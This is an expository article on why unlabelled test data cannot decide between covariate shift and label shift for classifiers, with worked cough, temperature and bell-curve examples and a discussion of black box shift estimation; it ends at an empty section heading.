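# Why unlabelled test data cannot settle which distribution-shift assumption is correct, and how causal direction can guide the choice

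## Labelled training data, unlabelled test data and the assumptions that connect them

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers fit it to examples whose categories are already recorded, then use it on new cases whose categories are not. Standard methods assume that the old and new cases come from the same distribution. Often they do not, and researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, or dataset shift. Correcting a classifier for it requires assuming that something stayed the same between the two sets. The two most popular assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, can both fit the same data but lead to different corrections.

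Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduce the problem with a thought experiment in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In August, a team trains a classifier on the past year's chest X-rays, labelled with physicians' diagnoses. In the training set, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the classifier flags about the same share of patients in the clinic. In January it flags 5%. The classifier has not changed, so the incoming X-rays must differ from the earlier ones. But the team does not know how many of the January patients have pneumonia, or whether the classifier is still accurate.

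The 5% is not a good estimate of the pneumonia rate because, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains, a count of positive predictions reflects the classifier's errors. The share of patients flagged is the hit rate times the share who are ill, plus the false-alarm rate times the share who are well. Suppose the classifier catches half of all pneumonia cases and wrongly flags one healthy patient in 2,000. When 0.1% of patients are ill, hits and false alarms each contribute about 0.05%, so the total matches the true rate even though the classifier misses half the sick and half of those it flags are healthy. If both error rates still held in January, 5% flagged would mean that nearly 10% of patients had pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues also suspect that 5% is an underestimate, since a classifier trained when the disease was rare should lean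 towards "no pneumonia" in doubtful cases. But a new X-ray machine that raised the false-alarm rate to about 5% would produce the same January figure with no extra pneumonia.

A similar problem arose in US hospitals at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff of possible sepsis. The program flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case, and 21% three weeks after. Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the number of daily alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. Wong and colleagues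 did not evaluate the program's accuracy, and the alert counts alone cannot distinguish an increase in sepsis from an increase in false alarms.

### What the data contain and what they lack

X denotes the features observed for a case, and Y denotes its class, the category to be predicted. A label is a recorded class. The training distribution P is the joint distribution of X and Y where labels are available, and the test distribution Q is the joint distribution where labels are missing. Many papers call P the source and Q the target. The prevalence of a class is the share of cases that belong to it, given by P(Y) in training and Q(Y) in test.

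Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, sets out the position in these terms. The analyst knows all of P. Of Q the analyst knows only the feature distribution Q(X): what the January X-rays look like, taken together. Three things remain unknown:

- the prevalence Q(Y), which is the current rate of pneumonia;
- the posterior Q(Y|X), the chance that a patient with a given X-ray has pneumonia;
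- the class-conditional distribution Q(X|Y), which describes the X-rays of the ill and of the well separately.

The posterior is the piece to get hold of, because the others follow from it. Averaging it over the observed features gives the prevalence,

Q(y) = Σₓ Q(x) · Q(y|x),

and averaging the posterior of whichever class f(x) the classifier predicts gives the classifier's accuracy,

accuracy = Σₓ Q(x) · Q(f(x)|x).

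Although accuracy is a single number, it is in general no easier to recover than the whole posterior. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, P and Q(X) determine its accuracy only when they also determine the posterior. Labelling some test cases would be the direct remedy, but Garg and colleagues note that fresh labels are expensive and slow to collect, particularly when the distribution keeps changing.

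Without an assumption linking Q to P, the training data are useless. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, the classifier would be wrong wherever it used to be right, and the pictures would look the same as if nothing had changed. Nobody expects such a swap, but the pictures cannot rule it out, so an assumption has to. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), analysts typically choose one of two models of the test distribution, label shift or covariate shift.

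### Two ways to write one distribution

Both assumptions come out of elementary probability. Any joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

On the first reading, we draw an X-ray from the pile and then ask how likely pneumonia is, given that X-ray. On the second, we first draw whether the patient is ill and then draw an X-ray of a person in that condition. Both factorisations are exact, and Storkey (2009), in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, notes that models built in different ways can be statistically equivalent in a static environment. The difference matters when the environment changes, because each factorisation suggests a different guess about which factor changed and which stayed the same.

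**Covariate shift** is the guess that goes with the first factorisation. The feature distribution changes and the posterior does not: Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X), so that

Q(X,Y) = Q(X) · P(Y|X).

Storkey's example of covariate shift is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk for someone who still smokes twenty cigarettes a day, so the old predictions remain valid for each individual. Covariate shift is also called feature shift or population drift. Some authors call it "sample selection bias" too, though that phrase properly describes one cause of a shift, the uneven collection of training cases.

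**Label shift** goes with the second factorisation. Prevalence changes and the class-conditional distributions do not: Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y), so that

Q(X,Y) = Q(Y) · P(X|Y).

In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka illustrates label shift with a spam filter trained on half spam and half ordinary mail, when only 10% of real messages are spam. Spam reads the same in training and in use, but is less common in use. In the clinic, label shift would mean that pneumonia became more common in January but looked the same on X-rays. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and, in one paper, "global drift".

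Label shift requires more work than covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the analyst has both factors, since Q(X) is observed and P(Y|X) was learned from the training data. Under label shift, Q(Y) is unknown, and the analyst must infer which class prevalences would combine the training class-conditional distributions into the test feature distribution.

**Concept shift** occurs when neither guess is right and the relation between features and classes has changed. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. The same drink is "soda" in one region and "pop" in another, so labels learned in the first region are wrong in the second. Similarly, if a clinic raises the blood-pressure threshold for recording hypertension, some patients change class even though their bodies have not changed. Concept shift is also called "concept drift", "functional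 relation change" and "class definition change".

| | Feature distribution | Prevalence | Class-conditional distributions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | usually change | same |
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | usually changes |
| Concept shift | may change | may change | change | changes |

González and colleagues stress that a change in prevalence does not establish label shift. If the smoking ban works, fewer people will get lung cancer, but that is still covariate shift. A change in the posterior does not establish concept shift either, because the posterior normally changes under label shift too. For example, a cough is more likely to indicate a disease during an epidemic, even if the disease produces coughs at the same rate as before. The exception is when the features determine the class with certainty. The posterior is then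 always 0 or 1, so a change in prevalence does not affect it, and covariate shift and label shift can both hold.

Papers on dataset shift define its terms differently, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing results. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the terms then in use and called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field". One definition of covariate shift they found has the posterior changing, whereas the usual definition holds it fixed. Their own definitions add a causal condition, reserving "covariate shift" for problems in which the features determine the class and "prior probability shift" for those in which the class determines the features.

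Recent work still confuses the types of shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in prevalence with the posterior held fixed. But prevalence is the average of the posterior over the feature distribution, so if the posterior is fixed, prevalence can change only when the feature distribution does. The definition therefore describes a kind of covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, instead defines label shift as a change in the class distribution with the feature distribution held fixed. That forces the posterior to change, which amounts to concept shift in the terms of the table.

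### Identifiability

However many January X-rays we collect, they can determine the January pneumonia rate only if that rate is identifiable, a concept economists developed in the 1940s. A quantity is identifiable if the observable distributions and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Here, the prevalence Q(Y) is identifiable if every test distribution that satisfies the assumptions and has the observed Q(X) gives the same prevalence.

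Sample size does not appear in this definition, and Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, left it out deliberately. He supposed that the investigator knows the distribution of the observations perfectly, as if from unlimited data, and asked what would still be unclear. His first example is a market for a single commodity in which the supply and demand curves both shift from one period to the next. The economist observes only the price and quantity at which the curves cross. Many pairs of slopes fit these observations equally well, and collecting more of them does not narrow the choice. Adding a new variable, with an assumption about its role, does help. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop and has no direct effect on demand, price, quantity and rainfall together identify the demand curve.

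Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, concludes that larger samples make the inferences we can already draw more precise but do not allow new kinds of inference. New kinds of inference require either new knowledge about the population or a different way of sampling it.

In the clinic, a week with 400 patients would determine the underlying share of positive predictions to within about two percentage points either way, and 40,000 patients would cut that to about a fifth of a point. Neither sample would show how many of the flagged patients are ill. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that more unlabelled test cases give a better estimate of the feature distribution but cannot reveal which of the compatible labellings produced it.

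An added assumption can identify the posterior on the test data. Garg and colleagues show that covariate shift does so if the test features fall within the range covered by the training data. Label shift also does so, but Lipton and colleagues require that every class in the test data also occur in the training data, and that the classifier's predictions differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. Knowing only that one of the two assumptions holds, but not which, is generally not enough to identify the posterior.

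### The cough example

Lipton and colleagues ask in passing what would happen if cough were the classifier's only feature. With numbers attached, that case is small enough to work through by hand. There is one feature, cough or no cough, and there are two classes, ill and well. In the training data 10% of people are ill. Of the ill, 80% cough; of the well, 20% do. Multiplying out gives the whole of P:

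| Training data | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Well | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The table shows both factorisations. Dividing each cell by its row total gives the class-conditional distributions. For example, 0.08 out of 0.10 means that 80% of ill people cough. Dividing each cell by its column total gives the posterior, so 0.08 out of 0.26 means that about 31% of people who cough are ill.

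In the test data, 50% of people cough. Suppose the sample is large enough that we can ignore sampling error. The analyst can then fill in the bottom row of the same table for the test distribution, 0.50 and 0.50, but not the rows above it.

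## Why the same observations fit both assumptions

Half of the people in the test data cough, and the analyst wants to know how many are ill. To complete a table of illness by cough, the analyst needs information from the training data. Under label shift, the analyst can reuse the cough rates among the ill and the well. Under covariate shift, the analyst can reuse the illness rates among people who do and do not cough. Either choice produces a complete table that matches the observed cough rate, but the two tables otherwise differ.

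### Solving the cough example twice

Under label shift, 80% of the ill and 20% of the well still cough, so the only unknown is q, the share of people who are ill. The overall cough rate is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives q = 0.5. Half of the people are ill, compared with a tenth in training:

| Test data under label shift | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
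| Ill | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Well | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dividing 0.40 by 0.50 shows that 80% of the people who cough are ill, up from 31% in training.

Under covariate shift, that 31% stays where it was (0.08/0.26, or 30.8%), and so does the 2.7% chance of illness among people who do not cough (0.02/0.74). Only the sizes of the two groups have changed. Prevalence is the average over the groups,

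0.5 × 0.308 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.167,

so about one person in six is ill. To three decimals, with small rounding differences in the row totals, the table is:

| Test data under covariate shift | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.154 | 0.014 | 0.167 |
| Well | 0.346 | 0.486 | 0.833 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The two tables have the same bottom row, which is all the analyst observes. But of 1,000 people, 500 are ill in the label shift table and 167 in the covariate shift table.

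Both tables could arise in practice. An outbreak of the disease would produce the first, if the illness caused coughs at the same rate as before. A survey that invited people with coughs until they made up half the participants would produce the second. Selecting people by their cough alone does not change how likely a given cougher is to be ill, but it raises the cough rates within each class, to 92% of the ill and 42% of the well.

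Collecting more unlabelled cases does not help distinguish the two assumptions. Suppose the analyst observes n people and records, in order, whether each one coughs. Any particular sequence has probability 0.5ⁿ under either table, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 for every possible sample, whatever its size.

The choice of table also determines which classifier to use. Consider two simple rules, one that calls everyone with a cough ill and one that calls everybody well:

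| Accuracy | Training | Test, label shift | Test, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call people who cough ill | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Call everybody well | 90% | 50% | 83% |

The cough rule is much better under label shift but much worse under covariate shift. An analyst who picks the wrong assumption would replace the better rule with the worse one, and could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

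If the analyst makes no assumption, the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 1. Let a be the chance of illness among people who cough and b the chance among people who do not. Since half the population coughs, the prevalence is 0.5a + 0.5b, which can take any value from 0 to 1 because a and b can. Perhaps nobody is ill and wildfire smoke is making half the population cough, or perhaps everybody has an illness that makes half of them cough. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* calls estimating prevalence "an ill-posed problem" for this reason.

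Tasche writes in the same paper that without test labels it is "impossible to distinguish" label shift from covariate shift from data alone. This is correct whenever both assumptions have a solution, as they do here. As a general claim it is slightly too broad, because a cough rate above 80% or below 20% would have been incompatible with label shift.

Agreement between estimators can make an assumption look better supported than it is. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* describes two ways to estimate prevalence under covariate shift and suggests using one to cross-check the other. The usual method averages the training posterior over the test cases, as above. The other weights each labelled training case by how common its features are in the test data relative to the training data, then takes the weighted share who are ill. People who cough get a weight of 0.50/0.26,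 or 1.92, and the others get 0.50/0.74, or 0.68, so the estimate is 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.02 × 0.68, which is again 0.167. This check can catch a badly fitted model or a coding mistake. It cannot test covariate shift, because the two formulas are algebraically equal and would give 16.7% even if half the population were ill.

### Updating the posterior when prevalence changes

Under label shift, the posterior changes in a way that follows from Bayes' theorem. The test posterior is proportional to Q(y) · P(x|y), since the class-conditional distribution is the same as in training. In training, P(x|y) equals P(y|x) · P(x) / P(y). Substituting this in, and dropping P(x) because it is the same for every class, gives

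Q(y|x) = [Q(y)/P(y)] · P(y|x) / Σₖ [Q(k)/P(k)] · P(k|x),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Each class's old posterior is multiplied by the factor by which that class has become more or less common, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The standard reference is Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, whose motivating case is the case-control study. Such studies recruit sick and healthy people in fixed proportions, so a classifier trained on them learns a prevalence that has nothing to do with the real one.

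With two classes, the formula is easiest to apply using odds. The odds of being ill were 1:9 in training and are 1:1 in the label shift table, nine times as high. Each person's odds therefore rise ninefold. For a person with a cough, they rise from 4:9 to 4:1, a probability of 80%, as found above. For a person without one, they rise from 1:36 to 1:4, a probability of 20%.

The formula needs the new prevalence, which the analyst usually does not know. Saerens and colleagues also gave an iterative method for estimating it from unlabelled cases. The method starts from the training prevalence, computes each case's posterior, averages the posteriors to get a new prevalence, and repeats. In the cough example, the first pass uses the training posterior unchanged, so it gives 16.7%, the covariate shift answer. The next two passes give 25% and 32%, and the estimates keep rising towards 50%, the label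 shift answer. An analyst who stops after one pass instead of running the method to the end is in effect assuming covariate shift instead of label shift, even though the program and data are the same.

### No method is right under both assumptions

The cough example has only one feature with two values, but Garg and colleagues show that the problem is general, so richer data would not remove the ambiguity. Their Proposition 1 is the earlier result that accuracy is in general no easier to recover than the posterior. They prove it by constructing a classifier whose accuracy is unknown whenever the posterior is.

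Suppose two posteriors, r(x) and s(x), both fit everything the analyst knows, where each gives the probability of class 1. They must differ on some features that occur in the test data. Build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever r(x) is larger than s(x), and class 1 wherever r(x) is smaller. Where it predicts class 0, it errs whenever the true class is 1, which is more likely under r. Where it predicts class 1, it errs whenever the true class is 0, which is also more likely under r. Its error rate is therefore higher under r everywhere that the posteriors differ, and nothing cancels. The total gap is

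Σₓ Q(x) · |r(x) − s(x)|,

which is greater than zero. In the cough example, illness is more likely under label shift both for people who cough and for people who do not. The construction therefore yields the rule that calls everybody well. Its error rate is simply the prevalence, so it is 50% or 16.7%.

The proposition concerns classifiers in general and does not imply that the accuracy of every particular classifier is unknown. For some classifiers, two different posteriors give the same accuracy.

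Garg and colleagues state as a corollary that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that uses only labelled training data and unlabelled test data must give the same estimate whenever those data are the same. The rule that calls everybody well has a true accuracy of 50% under one table and 83% under the other, so any single estimate will be wrong by more than 16 percentage points under at least one of them.

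This applies to Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labelled validation data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that data. It then estimates test accuracy as the share of test cases above the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must still fail on some shifts. Its good results are evidence that the threshold remained suitable for the test data in those datasets, but it may not in a new one.

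*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026), which studies a family of shifts in which features and classes can change together, points out that using a penalty to rank the solutions selects one without supplying the missing information. In the cough example, penalising changes in prevalence would favour covariate shift. The paper also gives a case in which assuming label shift does not determine the new prevalence. If features and classes are unrelated in training, a change in prevalence has no effect on the feature distribution. For instance, if 26% of both the ill and the well had a cough, the overall rate would stay at 26% whatever share of the population was ill.

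### An example with two bell curves

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a continuous feature that is normally distributed within each class. Its density is φ₁ in class 0 and φ₂ in class 1, with different means but the same variance of 1. In training, a share α of the cases belongs to class 0, so the feature density is p(x) = αφ₁(x) + (1 − α)φ₂(x). In the test data, the density is the same mixture with a different weight, βφ₁(x) + (1 − β)φ₂(x).

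Label shift and covariate shift both fit the test density perfectly. Under label shift, class 0 now makes up a share β of the cases, while under covariate shift, the feature values have changed in frequency but the posterior has not. Garg and colleagues compute the error rate of a classifier f under each explanation and conclude that the two rates differ for every f.

The conclusion is too strong, because of a sign error in the published derivation. Write E₁ for the error rate under covariate shift and E₂ for the rate under label shift. Each is a sum of two parts: class 0 cases that f assigns to class 1, and class 1 cases that f assigns to class 0. For the first part, the difference between the explanations depends on

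βφ₁ + (1 − β)φ₂ − (β/α) · p = φ₂ · (α − β)/α,

which agrees with the paper. For the second part, it depends on

βφ₁ + (1 − β)φ₂ − [(1 − β)/(1 − α)] · p = φ₁ · (β − α)/(1 − α).

The paper has α − β in the last numerator where the algebra gives β − α. With the printed sign, both parts push in the same direction and can never cancel. With the correct sign they push in opposite directions. Multiplying by the training posteriors, αφ₁/p for class 0 and (1 − α)φ₂/p for class 1, gives

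E₁ − E₂ = (α − β) · [M(f = 1) − M(f = 0)],

where M(f = 1) is the integral of φ₁φ₂/p over the region in which f predicts class 1, and M(f = 0) is the same integral over the rest. The quantity φ₁φ₂/p is large where the two bell curves overlap. If the classifier divides that overlap evenly between its two predictions, the error rates are equal.

Suppose the means are 0 and 2, the training classes are balanced, and the test density puts 20% of its weight on φ₁ and 80% on φ₂. A classifier that predicts class 1 above the midpoint, x = 1, has an error rate of 15.9% under both explanations. By symmetry, it makes mistakes equally often on both classes, so changing their shares doesn't change its error rate. A classifier that always predicts class 0 has an error rate of 80% under label shift and 66.5% under covariate shift. For one that always predicts class 1, label shift gives the lower error rate,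 20% compared with 33.5% under covariate shift. The same reversal occurs in the cough example, where the cough rule does better under label shift and the rule that calls everybody well does better under covariate shift.

The corollary still holds after the correction, because it needs only one classifier whose error rate differs between the explanations, and Proposition 1 guarantees that one exists. But the correction matters to a developer whose classifier is at the balance point. That developer could know the classifier's accuracy without knowing which of the two assumptions holds, provided that one of them does. They still wouldn't know the prevalence. In the numerical example, class 1 makes up 80% of the test cases under label shift and 66.5% under covariate shift.

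### The cost of a guarantee that holds either way

A cautious developer might avoid choosing between the assumptions by looking for a procedure that is safe under every possibility. Some classifiers make this feasible by returning a set of plausible classes, such as both "ill" and "well" when a case is doubtful. A common requirement is that the set include the true class for at least 90% of the cases in each class. Applying this to each class separately prevents good results on common classes from hiding failures on rare ones. However, a procedure can meet the requirement by always returning every class, which is useless because it doesn't narrow down the options.

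*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that a guarantee without test labels has a price when the shift is unrestricted. Its proof compares two test distributions with identical features. Translated to the cough example, 10% of the people who cough are ill in both. In one distribution nobody else is ill, and in the other everybody without a cough is ill too. In the latter, people without a cough make up 91% of the ill. To include "ill" in the sets of 90% of ill people, a procedure must therefore include it for at least 89% of those who do not cough. The general formula for this share is

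(θ − α)/θ,

where θ is the share of the class that lies in the disputed region and α is here the tolerated miss rate. Since the procedure has only features to go on, it must treat people without a cough in the same way when none of them is ill. Those extra entries are then wasted. They make the average set larger than necessary by 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45 classes per person, which is a lot when there are only two classes. Randomising the procedure does not avoid the cost.

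The comparison is extreme because it allows for the implausible case that every person without a cough is ill. If the two tables above are the only candidates, fewer prediction sets need "ill" added, but some still do. Under covariate shift, 92% of ill people cough, so including "ill" for people who cough is enough to reach 90% coverage. Under label shift, only 80% of ill people cough, so reaching 90% also requires including "ill" for half of the people who don't. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold under either assumption therefore has to add "ill" to the sets of a quarter of all people, although none of these additions is needed under covariate shift.

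Guarantees that rest on an assumption are still possible under the proposition. Under label shift, for example, a developer can set a separate threshold for each class on the training data and keep it, because the scores within each class have the same distribution as before. The paper reports a test of this on systems that recognise human actions from video, with a coverage target of 90%. When the camera view changed, the prediction sets included the true action in 93% of cases overall and 88% for the worst class. On another dataset, recorded with different sensors, coverage fell to 49% overall and almost zero for the worst class. According to the paper, no statistic available from the training thresholds alone can determine in advance which outcome will occur.

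### Older impossibility theorems

These results are easy to confuse with a better-known set of negative results in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). The paper asks what can be learned from a finite labelled training sample and a finite unlabelled test sample. In its framework, an assumption is sufficient if some algorithm can use it to come close to the best available classifier, with high probability, from samples whose size depends only on the desired precision and confidence, not on the particular distributions. The theorems assume that covariate shift holds and show that this assumption is not sufficient.

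The paper's simplest example places cases at evenly spaced points on a line. Training cases occupy the odd-numbered points and all belong to class 0, while test cases occupy the even-numbered points and all belong to class 1. Covariate shift holds, but only because the two sets share no points at which the posterior could have changed. If the points are close together, the two feature distributions are also nearly the same by the paper's measure, which compares the probability they place on each interval. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the training data is wrong on almost every test case.

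The proof of the general theorem adds another possible world, in which the even-numbered points belong to class 0. The training labels and the test features are distributed in the same way in both worlds. Any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, since every prediction that is right in one is wrong in the other. So for any algorithm there is a world in which, at least half the time, its error rate is 50% or more. Covariate shift and similar feature distributions are therefore not sufficient together. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift is also not sufficient when some single classifier does well on both training and test data. Similar feature distributions and a shared good classifier are sufficient together, and covariate shift then adds nothing, so Ben-David and colleagues call it "in a sense irrelevant in this setting".

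The obstacle in these theorems is that the learner has no labels at the points where it has to make predictions. Ben-David and colleagues kept the training and test points completely separate for simplicity, and note that giving the test points a very small probability in training would not change the outcome. With unlimited labelled data, the learner would then eventually see every point and covariate shift would identify the posterior, but a sample of fixed size would almost never include the test points. In the cough example, by contrast, there are only two feature values and both are common in training, so a few hundred labelled cases are enough to estimate the chance of illness for each. Those estimates solve the problem if covariate shift holds, so the remaining difficulty is deciding whether to assume it.

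*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) accordingly lists the 2010 theorems among results that assume covariate shift. It also lists a follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), in which Ben-David and Urner prove that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible feature values grows. Unlabelled test data are still useful, because they can make up most of those cases.

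One pair of examples in the 2010 paper does concern the choice between assumptions. Training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all belong to class 1 except those in a band near the top, say from 0.7 to 0.9. All test cases lie above 0.9. The classifier must use a single cut-off, assigning class 1 below it and class 0 above. Without reweighting, the best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, which assigns every test case to class 0. Reweighting the training data to match the test features, the standard correction for covariate shift, moves the cut-off to the top of the range and assigns every test case to class 1. If covariate shift holds, the test cases belong to class 1, and reweighting reduces the error rate from 100% to 0%. If the labels above 0.9 have flipped, reweighting raises the error rate from 0% to 100%, even though the training data and test features are the same as before.

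## What unlabelled test data can rule out

A cough rate of 50% fits both assumptions, but a rate of 90% rules out label shift. Setting the label shift formula for the cough rate, 0.2 + 0.6q, equal to 0.9 gives q = 1.17, so 117% of people would have to be ill. The ill, the well or both must therefore cough at a different rate than in training. Covariate shift still gives a possible prevalence, 28%.

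### Why features cannot refute covariate shift

Unlabelled test data cannot rule out covariate shift. If every test feature value also occurs in training, multiplying the test feature distribution Q(X) by the training posterior gives a valid joint distribution, Q(x) · P(y|x), which matches the observed features exactly and satisfies covariate shift by construction. Feature values that never occurred in training cannot refute covariate shift either because, as in Ben-David and colleagues' example, they have no training posterior that could have changed.

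Filling in the missing classes with the training posterior, then checking that the completed data have the same posterior as the training data, cannot test covariate shift, because the way the classes were filled in guarantees a match. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes the same mistake in statistics on incomplete records and warns that "not all that looks testable is testable". The counterpart of covariate shift in that field is the assumption that values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on the fully recorded variables. The paper includes a theorem that this assumption is testable if and only if more than one variable has missing values. In the classification problem only the class is missing, so covariate shift is not testable.

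Unlabelled test data can refute label shift but not covariate shift, even though the two definitions are the same with features and classes swapped. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that the two problems differ because the analyst observes the test features and not the test classes. If the analyst had only the test classes, the data could refute covariate shift but not label shift.

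### The mixture condition

Under label shift, the test features must satisfy

Q(x) = Σᵧ Q(y) · P(x|y).

Under label shift, the test feature distribution Q(X) is a mixture of the training class-conditional distributions, weighted by the test class prevalences. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) therefore treats prevalence estimation as finding these weights. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. If no such weights reproduce Q(X), the label shift assumption is false.

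With a single yes-or-no feature, the condition is weak. Any cough rate from 20% to 80% satisfies it. A feature with three values is much more demanding. Suppose a clinic records temperature as normal, raised or high:

| | Normal | Raised | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ill, training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Test distribution A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Test distribution B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

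Distribution A is an exact half-and-half mixture of the first two rows, so label shift fits it with a prevalence of 50%. Distribution B is not a mixture of those rows, so label shift cannot fit it. Matching its share of normal temperatures would require 50% of people to be ill, while matching the high temperatures would require 20% and the raised ones 200%.

Covariate shift fits both distributions. If 10% of people were ill in training, the chance of illness was 1.6% at a normal temperature, 14% at a raised one and 40% at a high one. Under covariate shift, these chances stay the same in the test data, so averaging them over the test features gives a prevalence of 18% for distribution A and 14% for distribution B.

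The extra value makes such a difference because the possible distributions over three values form a triangle, while the mixtures of two classes form only a line segment inside it, which has no area. A change in the symptoms of ill or well people will usually move the test distribution off that segment, although it may take a large sample to detect this. With only two values, the possible distributions form a line segment, and the mixtures in the cough example cover 60% of it.

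### Black box shift estimation

Nobody can tabulate the frequency of every possible chest X-ray, so the mixture condition is hard to apply directly. Lipton and colleagues instead pass every image through a classifier and work only with the predicted classes. They call this black box shift estimation because the method does not depend on how the classifier works inside.

The derivation starts by assuming label shift. Write ŷ for the predicted class. The prediction depends only on the features, so if the features within each class have the same distribution as before, the predictions do too: Q(ŷ|y) = P(ŷ|y). Adding up over the true classes gives

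Q(ŷ) = Σᵧ P(ŷ|y) · Q(y) = Σᵧ P(ŷ,y) · w(y),

where w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) is the factor by which class y has become more or less common. The analyst can estimate everything here except w. The joint frequencies P(ŷ,y) form the confusion matrix C, which comes from labelled cases held out while training the classifier. The left-hand side is a list μ of the share of test cases that the classifier puts in each class. There is one equation for each predicted class and one unknown for each true class, so in matrix form

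μ = Cw, and therefore w = C⁻¹μ.

For the rule that calls everyone with a cough ill, the confusion matrix is the training table from the cough example. When half the test population coughs, the equations are

0.08 · w(ill) + 0.18 · w(well) = 0.5

0.02 · w(ill) + 0.72 · w(well) = 0.5.

The solution is w(ill) = 5 and w(well) = 0.556. Multiplying these by the training prevalences of 10% and 90% gives 50% ill and 50% well, which matches the label shift answer found earlier. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, weighting each labelled case by the w for its class.

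The method needs C to be invertible, which means that no class's predictions can be reproduced by combining those of other classes. The rule that predicts "well" for everybody fails this condition because its predictions are the same at any prevalence. A classifier with only two outputs likewise cannot determine the shares of three diseases. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes the same limitation for an auxiliary variable that has fewer values than the missing outcome.

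Lipton and colleagues say that the condition holds in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for true members of that class than for members of any other. That is enough with two or three classes but not with four. Suppose the classifier's predictions are distributed as follows:

| True class | Predicts 1 | Predicts 2 | Predicts 3 | Predicts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
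| 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 40% |

Each prediction is most common for its own class, but an equal mixture of classes 1 and 2 produces every prediction 25% of the time, and so does an equal mixture of classes 3 and 4. Developers therefore can't distinguish these two populations by their predictions, however much test data they collect. This does little harm in practice, because they can check the matrix before they deploy the classifier.

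Lipton and colleagues prove that if label shift holds, every test class occurs in training and C is invertible, then the estimates converge to the true values as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. This is true even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased, but a poor classifier makes the estimates noisier. In the cough example, the estimated prevalence is the observed cough rate minus 0.2, divided by 0.6, so an error of one percentage point in the cough rate causes an error of about 1.7 points in the prevalence. If the ill coughed only 25% of the time, the divisor would be 0.05 and the same error in the cough rate would shift the prevalence by 20 points.

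Lipton and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1966 work on screening tests in epidemiology. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* inverts the same kind of matrix to recover an income distribution when people's income affects whether they report it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) still calls black box shift estimation the appropriate tool for measuring label shift from unlabelled data.

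The convergence result assumes label shift, so an analyst cannot use it to decide whether label shift holds. If covariate shift holds instead, the estimate still converges, but generally to the wrong prevalence. Lipton and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first to try even when label shift fails. Following that advice is risky without a separate check of the assumption.

### Equations that always have a solution

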